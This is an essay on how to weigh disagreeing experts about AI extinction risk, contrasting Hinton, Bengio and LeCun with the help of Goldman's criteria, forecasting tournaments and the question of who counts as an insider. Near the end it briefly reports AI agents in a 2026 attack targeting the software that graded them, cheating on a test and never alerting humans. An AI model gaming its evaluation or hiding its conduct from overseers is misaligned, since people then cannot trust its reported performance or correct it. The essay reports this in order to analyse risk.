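| Unexamined | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.855) ≈ 9% |
| Considered | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.81) ≈ 3.6% |

The considered dismissal should cut the reader's estimate of the probability by almost two thirds, while the unexamined one should barely change it. The inputs are invented, but the comparison holds for any numbers with the same pattern.

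A reader may also mistake an unconsidered dismissal for a considered one. Suppose she lowered her estimate to 3.6% on the strength of a dismissal, and the researcher later admits that he had never looked closely at the argument. She should then go back up to about 9%. She has learned nothing new about AI, but she now knows that the dismissal was weaker evidence than she had thought. Bengio's admission should have had a similar effect on anyone who had relied on his lack of concern in 2016.

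In principle, ten unexamined dismissals can be as strong evidence as one considered dismissal. The likelihood ratio of an unexamined dismissal (its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false) is 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. Multiplying ten of these ratios gives about 0.33, the same as for one considered dismissal. But the ratios can be multiplied only if the ten researchers reached their views independently. If each assumed that a colleague had checked the argument, the ten dismissals together are little more evidence than one. The mood Selman described in 2009 suggests that many researchers were reassuring each other.

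A researcher can also consider one part of a claim more carefully than another. Leading researchers who said that human-level AI was far off based their forecasts on years of experience with systems that failed at simple tasks, though some of those forecasts turned out to be badly wrong. Their silence on whether a superintelligence would be safe was much weaker evidence, because few of them had studied the question. Anyone who took Hinton's calm as a sign that people could control a superintelligence had misread him, since he had told Khatchadourian the opposite.

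Hinton likes to recall how, when he was about nine, he heard his father discuss continental drift in a radio programme. Alfred Wegener, a climatologist, had found matching fossils and soil types on continents far apart, but nearly all geologists thought the idea was rubbish, and according to Hinton they refused to allow it in textbooks. Wegener was right that the continents had moved. Hinton compares this to the way AI researchers once treated neural networks, and the comparison applies equally well to the way they treated warnings about superintelligence. But he also tells young researchers that most ideas of this kind turn out to be wrong. The story shows that a near-unanimous dismissal can be worth little if it doesn't deal with the evidence, but not that the people whom experts dismiss are usually right.

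### Objections

Two reversals are a small and selected sample. If 1% of 1,000 senior AI researchers became alarmed for bad reasons in an exciting year, that would be ten people, and newspapers would interview the most famous of them. So some eminent people changing their minds is weak evidence about AI.

ACM named Hinton, Bengio and LeCun joint winners in 2019, before Hinton or Bengio changed his mind, so it did not choose them to make a point about AI risk. Two changes of mind in a group of three are harder to dismiss than two in a thousand. But Hinton and Bengio are friends who read each other's work, and in his essay Bengio credits Hinton's Cambridge lecture with explaining why human-level AI would quickly lead to something superhuman. Their reversals are therefore stronger evidence than one reversal but weaker than two independent ones.

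A fair sample would also include people who moved the other way, but no senior researcher seems to have publicly gone from treating extinction as a pressing danger to dismissing it. Hinton has become somewhat more hopeful that developers could design AI that cares about people, but he still thinks the risk is serious. Full reversals of this kind would be rare anyway, because few leading researchers were worried before 2023, and hard to notice, because someone who quietly stops worrying has no reason to resign or call a newspaper. Surveys don't settle the matter, because each one samples different people and a median can stay the same while individuals move in both directions. Still, AI companies that want fewer rules would welcome a famous convert to optimism, so it would be surprising if one existed and nobody had publicised the change of mind.

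LeCun, by contrast, has examined the arguments, debated them in public and kept his view. On the numbers above, his dismissal should count for as much as ten unexamined dismissals from independent colleagues. Anyone who discounts the old scepticism because it was careless has to take his more seriously for the same reason. The reversals do show that his position now has to rest on his argument about control. He can no longer point to broad agreement among the laureates that the whole question is premature, and he doesn't try to.

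The hardest objection is that people who expect to change their minds should do so at once. Suppose someone gives a claim a 2% chance, but thinks there is an even chance that new evidence will raise her estimate to 10% by next year, and that otherwise it will stay at 2%. Her estimate today should be the average of the two, 6%. If Hinton knew in 2015 that he would be frightened once superintelligence came close, and expected it to come close eventually, why wasn't he frightened then?

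Hinton could not have foreseen in 2015 that his forecast would shrink so much, so he could not have adopted the shorter one then. Similarly, a family who expect their roof to last 40 years can reasonably leave it alone, and nobody can blame them if a surveyor later says it will last only four. But they could have asked earlier how long replacing it would take and what it would cost. Hinton and Bengio could also have asked at any time how long it would take to learn to control AI and what that would require, since the answers didn't depend on a chatbot.

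Bengio's essay uses an example from nuclear physics to explain why scientists put off such questions. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. He thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Etzioni took Fermi's side in 2015 when he told Khatchadourian, "I am a scientist. Show me the evidence". Waiting for evidence is a good rule for deciding what to publish, but it can leave people unprepared when the evidence arrives.

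Hinton and Bengio could have prepared without stopping their research or believing that catastrophe was likely. All three laureates had signed the 2015 letter in favour of more work on safety. Bengio recalls that he thought it was good that some people studied the subject and was "quite content" to leave it to them.

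## Whether building AI makes someone an authority on its dangers

Until 2023, Bengio, Hinton and LeCun left the study of AI's dangers mostly to other people. Their expertise in neural networks did not make them authorities on what neural networks might do to humanity. The judgment of people who build AI is good evidence about what current systems can do, weaker evidence about how fast they will improve or what goals they will acquire, and little evidence about how governments and companies will respond.

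### Choosing between experts who disagree

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson who can't judge a question herself could reasonably trust one expert over another. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help her:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what qualified judges think of them, including the credentials those judges award
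- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record

The three laureates' credentials can't show which of them is right about the risk, because ACM gave them the same prize for overlapping work. Other AI researchers' opinions don't settle much either, since their estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to more than 25%.

Arguments are more useful, though a layperson can't check most of an expert's technical premises. Goldman thought she could still notice how the experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warned that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. The vote at the Munk Debate is therefore weak evidence for LeCun, even apart from the trouble with counting it. Bengio does slightly better on Goldman's test, because his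 essays address his opponents' arguments one at a time, while LeCun's main answer on instrumental goals is a design that nobody has built.

Goldman also distinguished two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert holds an unusually large number of true beliefs about the main questions in a field. In the weak sense, she knows the evidence and how leading researchers interpret it, even if her conclusions are wrong. Nobody can yet show that they are a strong expert on whether people could control a superintelligence, because no superintelligence exists to check their answers against. Anyone can become a weak expert by reading, and Bengio has probably become one by chairing the International AI Safety Report.

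### When an argument makes its author's standing irrelevant

Yudkowsky, who has no degree, has an obvious reason to prefer arguments to credentials. His essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* describes a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager who each make a surprising statement about rocks without explaining it. A listener reasonably believes the geologist and doubts the teenager. Two other people then make surprising statements about physics, one with a detailed argument and references, the other with an argument that needs several leaps of faith. Here the listener should pay attention to the arguments.

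Yudkowsky's claim is that once someone fully understands an argument, learning who made it should not change her mind further. In symbols,

P(claim | argument, author) = P(claim | argument).

Eminent people tend to have good arguments, so an author's standing is evidence that their argument is good. A reader who can already see how good the argument is doesn't need that evidence.

The equation holds only if she can judge every step and knows about any counter-evidence. Yudkowsky accepts that people rarely manage this in practice, and that a good authority is more likely to know about counter-evidence. His own record is an example. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that the case for a sudden jump in AI capability had significant gaps in the early 2000s, so it would have been unreasonable to be very confident in it then. Other people later published arguments for a slower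 rise, and some readers became much more sympathetic to that view. A reader in 2005 could have followed every step of the case for a sudden jump without knowing what was missing.

Philosophers who follow Goldman are more pessimistic about judging arguments directly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of his approach, says he and his successors had very good reasons to assess the experts rather than the issue, since experts' training gives them a large advantage over laypeople.

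A layperson can judge some steps of the argument for extinction risk herself, but needs experts for others. Anyone can see why a system can't finish a task after someone has switched it off, so Hinton's Nobel Prize adds almost no reason to believe that step. But a layperson can't easily tell whether current training methods would produce a system that makes long-range plans and resists shutdown. She has to rely partly on people who train such systems, and the three who shared the Turing Award disagree.

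### Which parts of the claim need machine-learning skill

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently without being able to do it. Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test, physicists compared his written answers with a specialist's and could not reliably tell which were his.

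The laureates all have contributory expertise in deep learning, but before 2023 none of them was known for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Bengio has since taken up that work. Yudkowsky helped develop the theory of alignment, but his expertise in training neural networks is at most interactional. A political scientist might be the only one with contributory expertise in how rival countries behave in an arms race.

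The claim that AI could cause human extinction draws on several fields, so a person can be an authority on one part of it and a layperson on another.

| Part of the claim | Value of machine-learning skill | Other relevant expertise |
|---|---|---|
| What models can do now | High | Testing models in realistic tasks |
| How fast they will improve | Moderate | Forecasting, economics, chip manufacturing |
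| How their goals form | Moderate, since nobody has trained a superintelligence | Alignment research |
| How institutions respond | Low | Political science, law, history |

All three laureates rely on claims about institutions, the subject on which their prize gives them the least authority. LeCun expects companies to hold back systems they can't make safe. Hinton thinks competition makes a pause impossible. Bengio's estimate of the risk depends on how well defences would work against threats such as an engineered disease, and a public health official may know more about that than he does.

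This limits how much testimony about one part of the claim should change anyone's estimate of the total risk. A reader who thinks a superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone might be made certain by Hinton that one is coming. Her estimate of the total risk still can't go above 20% unless she also changes her mind about what it would do.

### How well AI experts know safety research

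If machine-learning researchers study how goals form as part of their ordinary work, most should know the basic ideas of AI safety, the field that examines this. Field (2025) tested this with a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning.

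A third of the respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. The figure was 63% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate goals, and only 21% knew that concept well or fairly well. None were that unfamiliar with machine-learning algorithms, but 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, the standard name for choosing a model by how few errors it makes on its training data. A person can use an idea daily without recognising its textbook name, and the same may be true of safety concepts. Although most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

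People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concluded that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises.

Field's data can't show whether people worried about AI before or after they read about safety. People who are already worried have more reason to read about it, and Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship programme on AI risk. His average scores for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only about seven of them rated the statements. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity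 with the concept accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

Field also gave each participant one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, a clear summary by a respected insider should have had more effect, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

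Given the survey, a reader can't assume that someone who has published at NeurIPS has studied how AI might escape control. But 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The survey gives no reason to discount LeCun's scepticism, since he has heard the arguments many times.

### The laureates' track records

Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence of who is an expert. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. An expert who repeatedly gets such questions right must know something that other people don't.

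Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were right to pursue neural networks when most of their colleagues thought the approach hopeless. This is strong evidence that they understand what learning algorithms can do. But since all three were right about this, it doesn't help anyone choose between their views on AI's dangers.

Their later forecasts are less impressive. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ them. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had been talking only about analysing images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and hospitals have to consider who is liable for mistakes. Hinton's forecast was most wrong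 about how hospitals work, which he knew much less about than image recognition.

He has also underestimated how fast AI would progress. He expected to wait a long time for an AI system that could explain jokes, and then PaLM did it. Because he has predicted progress both too early and too late, a listener can't correct his forecasts just by adding or subtracting a few years. His estimates of when superintelligence will arrive therefore need wide margins on both sides.

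LeCun's best-known mistake was about what language models could learn. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so a model trained only on text would never learn this, however powerful it became. By early 2023 OpenAI's chatbots were answering questions of this kind correctly. LeCun could reply that a correct sentence about a table doesn't show that a model could guide a robot's hand, and his broader claim about physical understanding remains open. But he had said such models would never learn this specific example, and they did within about a year. His 2023 prediction that better designs would replace language models within five years runs until 2028.

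On Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast in September 2026, Huang attacked Hinton's record. "All of his predictions have been wrong", he said, adding that the 10 to 20% risk of extinction was "not grounded on science", according to Constantin. In October Hinton replied in the Guardian that he had been describing a risk, not making a specific prediction. He also pointed out that AI agents going rogue and communicating with one another, which sceptics had once treated as fiction, had since become real.

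Huang was wrong about "all", because Nvidia earns most of its money from chips that run neural networks, which is evidence that Hinton's most important prediction came true. Huang was right that nobody has a scientific method for arriving at 10 to 20%, as Hinton has more or less admitted. Hinton's reply about rogue agents is fair against people who called such things impossible, but he deserves credit as a forecaster only to the extent that he predicted them beforehand.

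Humanity's survival over the next decade would reveal little about how well the laureates judge extinction risk. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction in that time and another gives almost none. The first is then giving survival a 90% chance and the second nearly 100%. If humanity survives, someone who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should still give the first a 47% chance of being right. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Tests of the laureates' judgement on extinction therefore have to be indirect.

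### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The largest indirect test so far began in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. The rest were experts in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons.

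Participants made forecasts individually and then in teams, with prizes for good written reasons. The long-range answers couldn't be scored until 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. This encourages careful thought, but someone who knows the crowd's opinions can do well even when the crowd is wrong. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, noted that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers.

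| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. Different expectations about timing explain only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose to 1% and the experts' to 6%, which was still six times as high. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among ways of reducing such risks, both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share.

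Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
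|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

This supports the idea that people who work on AI know more about its rate of progress. On the Olympiad, the experts gave the actual result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four tests would favour the experts by about 65 to one, but that greatly overstates their success, because the results share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. Anyone who underestimated them on one test was likely to do so on the others.

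Across all 38 questions with known answers, including those on climate technology and weapons, the experts' advantage disappeared. Experts answering in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed the current trend would continue. People who made more accurate short-range forecasts weren't consistently more or less worried about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that short-term accuracy gives little evidence so far about whose long-term estimates to trust.

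The tournament therefore suggests that the experts knew more than the superforecasters about how quickly AI would improve, but not that they knew more about whether it would kill people. Hinton and Bengio shortened their forecasts in 2023 because of the same sort of fast progress that surprised the superforecasters, but their conclusions about whether AI can be controlled need other support.

### Eight weeks of argument

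The researchers also tested whether longer discussion would bring the two sides together. In April and May 2023, as Hinton was leaving Google, they recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Over eight weeks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (March 2024), the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31.

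The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion had little to do with these small changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

All 11 concerned participants were experts and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, but this doesn't show that expertise causes concern, because the organisers had chosen each group for its opinion. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned participants.

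The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. They also differed surprisingly little about the next few years. The best test they found was whether AI systems could survive and copy themselves without human help, and knowing the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between them.

The two groups differed more in their starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants began with the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the groups agreed more closely about the next thousand years. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the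 concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

LeCun has something in common with the sceptics. He remembers that experiments, not theorems, vindicated neural networks, and he wants to make AI safe by building it and correcting its faults. Knowing how to train a network doesn't help anyone decide how much to trust a four-step argument about a machine that doesn't exist. Philosophers, whose job is to study arguments, may have as much right to an opinion on that as engineers.

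### Speaking against interest

A warning about AI from someone whose reputation or income depends on it gets some credibility because the warning could harm that person. Courts sometimes accept second-hand reports of a statement that harmed the person who made it for a similar reason, since people rarely confess to debts they don't owe.

Goldman gave the example of a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen better drugs to study, but readers should still give less weight to a favourable report that a company paid for, and more to an unfavourable one, because the company had reason to hope for a favourable result.

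Hinton's and Bengio's 2023 warnings were against their interest in this sense, because they cast doubt on the work that had made both men famous. Hinton was 75 and could afford to leave Google, so the harm to him was mostly to his reputation, and the publicity may have offset some of it. Both men are now well known for their warnings and lose little by repeating them, so their first statements deserve more of this extra credit than their latest interviews.

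LeCun's claim that language models won't lead to human-level AI now suits his company, and his claim that AI won't wipe out humanity suits nearly everyone who builds it. Both may be true, but neither goes against his interest, so neither gains credibility that way. Huang has a more obvious conflict, since fear of AI could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. In the same podcast, he said that laboratories that lack control of their AI should not release it. That remark deserves more weight than his attack on Hinton because AI laboratories are among his customers.

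People who speak against their own interests are less likely to be lying or thinking wishfully, but that doesn't make them better informed. Researchers who warn about the technology they helped build are probably sincere, but others should still check their reasoning.

### Two warnings or one

A second expert who agrees with the first adds less evidence if he is partly repeating what he heard. Goldman described a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

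Let H be a claim, and suppose that X and then Y say they believe it. The likelihood ratio for their combined testimony is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The second fraction measures what Y adds. If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when H is true, the fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing. This holds even if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as the truth of H makes no difference to when he does.

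Suppose a reader gives the extinction-risk claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. She hears warnings from Hinton and Bengio, each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She also hears LeCun's denial, which is a third as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

| How Bengio's warning relates to Hinton's | Calculation | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
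| Fully independent | 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 1/3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Partly independent, with a ratio of 1.5 | 1/9 × 3 × 1.5 × 1/3 | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| A repetition, with a ratio of 1 | 1/9 × 3 × 1 × 1/3 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

If Bengio only repeated Hinton, their warnings would count as one, and LeCun's denial would cancel it, leaving the reader's estimate unchanged. The 25% is the chance that the extinction risk isn't negligible, not the chance that AI will cause extinction.

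Hinton and Bengio probably belong in the middle row, because Bengio drew on Hinton's argument but had started to worry on his own. Goldman allows for this partial independence, in which a second expert hears the first one's reasons but looks for his own objections. The two men had also seen the same new models, so if GPT-4 gave a misleading impression of how close superintelligence was, it could have misled both.

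Similar problems affect larger groups. In the 2023 exchange, both sides said that learning whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030 would be highly informative. That is reasonable if the peers will have examined new evidence themselves, but if each is waiting to see what the others think, the whole group could change its mind without anyone having learned anything about AI.

Dependence can also make the case against the claim look stronger than it is. LeCun reached his view through his own arguments, but a reader may have started at 10% partly because she knew that researchers like him were sceptical. If so, she would count some of that scepticism twice by giving his denial full weight.

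## What remains of the line between insiders and outsiders

Hinton's warnings and LeCun's denials carry weight because both men are insiders. But people who argue about AI risk use that word in at least four senses:

- Contribution: the person has done recognised research in machine learning.
- Access: the person can see how AI systems behave before a company releases them.
- Money: the person's income depends on the AI industry.
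- Study: the person has spent years on the question of whether advanced AI could escape human control.

If someone has contributed to the field, that is a reason to trust them about how neural networks work. If they have studied the argument for extinction risk, that is a reason to trust them about the argument. People with inside access know facts that others don't. A financial stake is mostly a reason to doubt what someone says, unless saying it could cost them money.

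The table applies these senses to eight people. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, so he can represent current laboratory researchers.

| Person | Contribution | Access | Money | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Yes | Until 2023, at Google | Google salary until 2023 | Since 2023 |
| Bengio | Yes | None known | No, apart from some donors | Since 2023 |
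| LeCun | Yes | Until he left Meta | Yes, runs AMI Labs | Debates it often, but works on other problems |
| Russell | Yes | None known | No, a professor | For more than ten years |
| Bostrom | No | None known | No | For more than 20 years |
| Yudkowsky | No | None known | No, lives on donations to his institute | For more than 20 years |
| Gebru | Yes | Until 2020, at Google | Google salary until 2020 | Studies present harms instead |
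| Hubinger | Yes, in alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes, full time |

Only Hubinger is an insider in all four senses. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are insiders in one sense, where Hinton and Bengio were beginners in 2023.

Money is the hardest criterion to use in separating insiders from outsiders. Bengio founded LawZero to keep his research away from commercial pressure. By June 2025 it had received almost $30 million, according to Finansavisen's *«AI-gudfar» hevder dagens AI-modeller lyver* (2025). The donors included a foundation set up by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. Organisations that work on AI risk also find it easier to raise money when people are frightened, so LeCun's side is not the only one with a financial interest.

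### The argument that the division is over

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who uses the name jai argued that the events of May 2023 had removed one of the main reasons for ignoring warnings about AI. That reason can be set out as an argument:

1. No real AI expert believes the extinction-risk claim.
2. If no expert believes a claim about their own subject, other people can safely ignore it.
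3. So other people can safely ignore the extinction-risk claim.

Hinton and Bengio's warnings plainly disproved the premise that AI experts don't worry about the risk. It had never been true, since Turing, Russell and Legg had all voiced the worry, but in 2015 a sceptic could dismiss them as exceptions. It is much harder to dismiss the two most cited computer scientists in the world that way. jai wrote that people can still object to the claim, but not on the grounds that it is a fringe idea experts don't take seriously.

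LeCun's own version was more careful. According to jai, he said that people "terrified of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) were "rarely the people who actually build AI models". Two exceptions don't refute that claim, because he said only "rarely". The AI Impacts surveys are better evidence against it, because at least half of the researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 5% or more.

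Even a complete refutation of the idea that AI experts don't worry about the risk would only remove a reason for ignoring the warnings. If someone says that no doctor recommends a drug, and two eminent doctors then recommend it, the drug may still not work, but patients have one less reason to ignore the trials.

Insiders also still disagree. Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, now runs the AI company Cohere. He blamed the break-ins of summer 2026 on weak containment rather than any drive towards autonomy, though he also called these models the most powerful cyberweapons ever created. Not all the sceptics build AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised language models for years, and his *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) rejected the idea that AI would wipe people out by 2030.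 Knowing whether someone builds AI is no longer enough to guess what they think about extinction.

### Credit for being early

On 8 October 2026 the news site Transformer published an open letter from Bengio (2026) to researchers at frontier laboratories. He wrote that he had "minimized the arguments of some of my colleagues", and he wondered whether the world would be better off if he had listened to "those who warned us much earlier". He didn't name them, but Russell is the obvious candidate among his colleagues, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky had warned even earlier.

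There is a good case for giving the early outsiders credit. They worked on the problem when it brought them little except ridicule, so a literature already existed when Bengio began to read about AI safety in 2023. They also drew other people into the field. If making AI safe takes decades, early warnings matter most, because a warning that comes once the danger is obvious is too late to be of much use.

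The early writers on AI risk may have been right about the danger for the wrong reasons. Much of their theory was about a machine with an explicit goal that rewrites its own code. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed about networks that learn from human writing, which few of the early writers had foreseen. A correct warning would therefore not show that the early writers understood the cause of the danger.

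The idea of instrumental goals carried over from the old theory to the new systems, and the attack on Hugging Face gives it some support. The agents' main target was the software that would grade them, which could have helped them score well. However, NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that they had already found a way to cheat on the test.

Other parts of their behaviour surprised people who had worried about AI for years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, told NPR that he had expected the agents to be more selfish and to inform on one another. At most six of them considered alerting a human, and none did. Some gave up their remaining computing resources to collect information for the others.

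Many early warnings on other subjects have failed. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Farmers grew far more food than he expected, and famine on that scale didn't happen. Suppose 100 small groups each warn of a different catastrophe, experts dismiss them all, and five turn out to be right. People will remember the five and may decide that dismissed groups have special insight, but anyone who had believed all 100 would have been wrong 95 times. So being early and unpopular is poor evidence of good judgement unless the reasons were good too.

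It is also too soon to say that the outsiders were right about extinction. Even a good outcome might not settle the question. Engineers spent years fixing computers before the year 2000, little went wrong, and people still argue about whether they prevented a disaster or exaggerated the danger.

Marcus goes further and charges that the warnings helped create the danger. He thinks a decade of talk about doom has mostly made the AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear that a product could end the world and conclude that it must be valuable. Some history supports him. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Legg had already co-founded DeepMind despite his own worries. But Google and Facebook were hiring deep-learning researchers for ordinary commercial reasons,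 so powerful AI would probably have arrived without the warnings, though perhaps later.

The early outsiders deserve credit for taking the question seriously and starting work on it, but that doesn't make their estimates of the risk reliable. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A reader can admire how early Yudkowsky took up the question and still find that title far too confident.

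### A laureate and an amateur

Suppose a woman won the Turing Award for work on neural networks but has never read the arguments about AI risk. Her neighbour is an accountant who can't train a network but has spent years reading both sides. Which of them should a friend ask whether AI could cause human extinction?

Someone deciding whether to trust a Turing Award laureate or an accountant about AI risk could ask each of them about a different part of the question. Suppose the laureate has an 80% chance of being right about when superhuman AI will arrive, but can only guess whether people could control it, so her chance there is 50%. The accountant has a 55% chance of being right about timing and a 65% chance of being right about control. If these chances are independent, the laureate will be right about both parts 40% of the time, and the accountant 36% of the time. Asking the laureate about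 timing and the accountant about control will give two right answers 52% of the time.

The numbers are invented and may be too favourable to the accountant. People who spend years reading about extinction usually found it plausible before they started, and he may have followed one side more closely than he realises. If he has read only books that agree with him, his judgement about control may be no better than the laureate's guess.

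If the laureate took three months off to read, she could learn most of what the accountant knows, but he could never acquire her 40 years of experience. This is the best reason to care more about what eminent researchers think. Before 2023, many people already trusted them for it, though it applies only to researchers who have done the reading.

Reading the arguments may not be enough to change a researcher's mind. Bengio had read Russell's book by 2019, but in his open letter he describes the years before ChatGPT as a time of "motivated reasoning". The accountant has no life's work in AI to protect, so he may find it easier to follow an unwelcome argument to its conclusion. A laureate who reads everything might still disagree with the accountant, as LeCun does with Bengio.

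### Insiders who went unheard

Some insiders had warned about AI years before Hinton left Google, but about different harms. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Two years later, while Gebru was at Google, she and several colleagues wrote a paper warning that large language models absorb prejudices from their training text, use a great deal of energy, and write so fluently that readers assume the models understand the text they produce. Google wanted the paper withdrawn or its employees' names taken off it. Gebru left in December 2020. She says Google fired her, while the company says she resigned.

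When she spoke up, Gebru had a research record, access and a salary to lose, so she was an insider in three of the four senses. Researchers who share her concerns complain that the press treated Hinton as the insider who finally told the truth, though he praised the company that had pushed her out. When CNN asked him in May 2023 about Google's earlier critics, he said their concerns were not as existentially serious as his.

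They have a point about who gets heard. Gebru's case shows that a research record and access don't guarantee attention, and that fame and a frightening subject help a great deal. Hinton's reply compares the size of the harms, but the ones Gebru warned about were already happening, while the one he warned about might never happen. But her complaint doesn't count against the extinction-risk claim, because a newspaper's neglect of one danger isn't evidence of whether another is real.

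Gebru also disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about who is to blame for harm from AI. When the pause letter came out in 2023, she and her co-authors replied that the harm results from what people and companies do, and that talk of powerful digital minds obscures this. Bengio partly agrees with her. In February 2026 he told Transformer that the use of AI to build monopolies or entrench politicians gets too little attention. A law requiring companies to report what goes wrong with their systems would serve both camps.

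### Laboratory staff as witnesses

By autumn 2026, none of the three laureates worked at a frontier laboratory. The people who could see unreleased models were mostly younger and little known.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported the next day that he had criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, in posts on X. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so he was the kind of person LeCun had said was rarely afraid. According to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, he left two months before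 his shares in the company were due to vest, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing.

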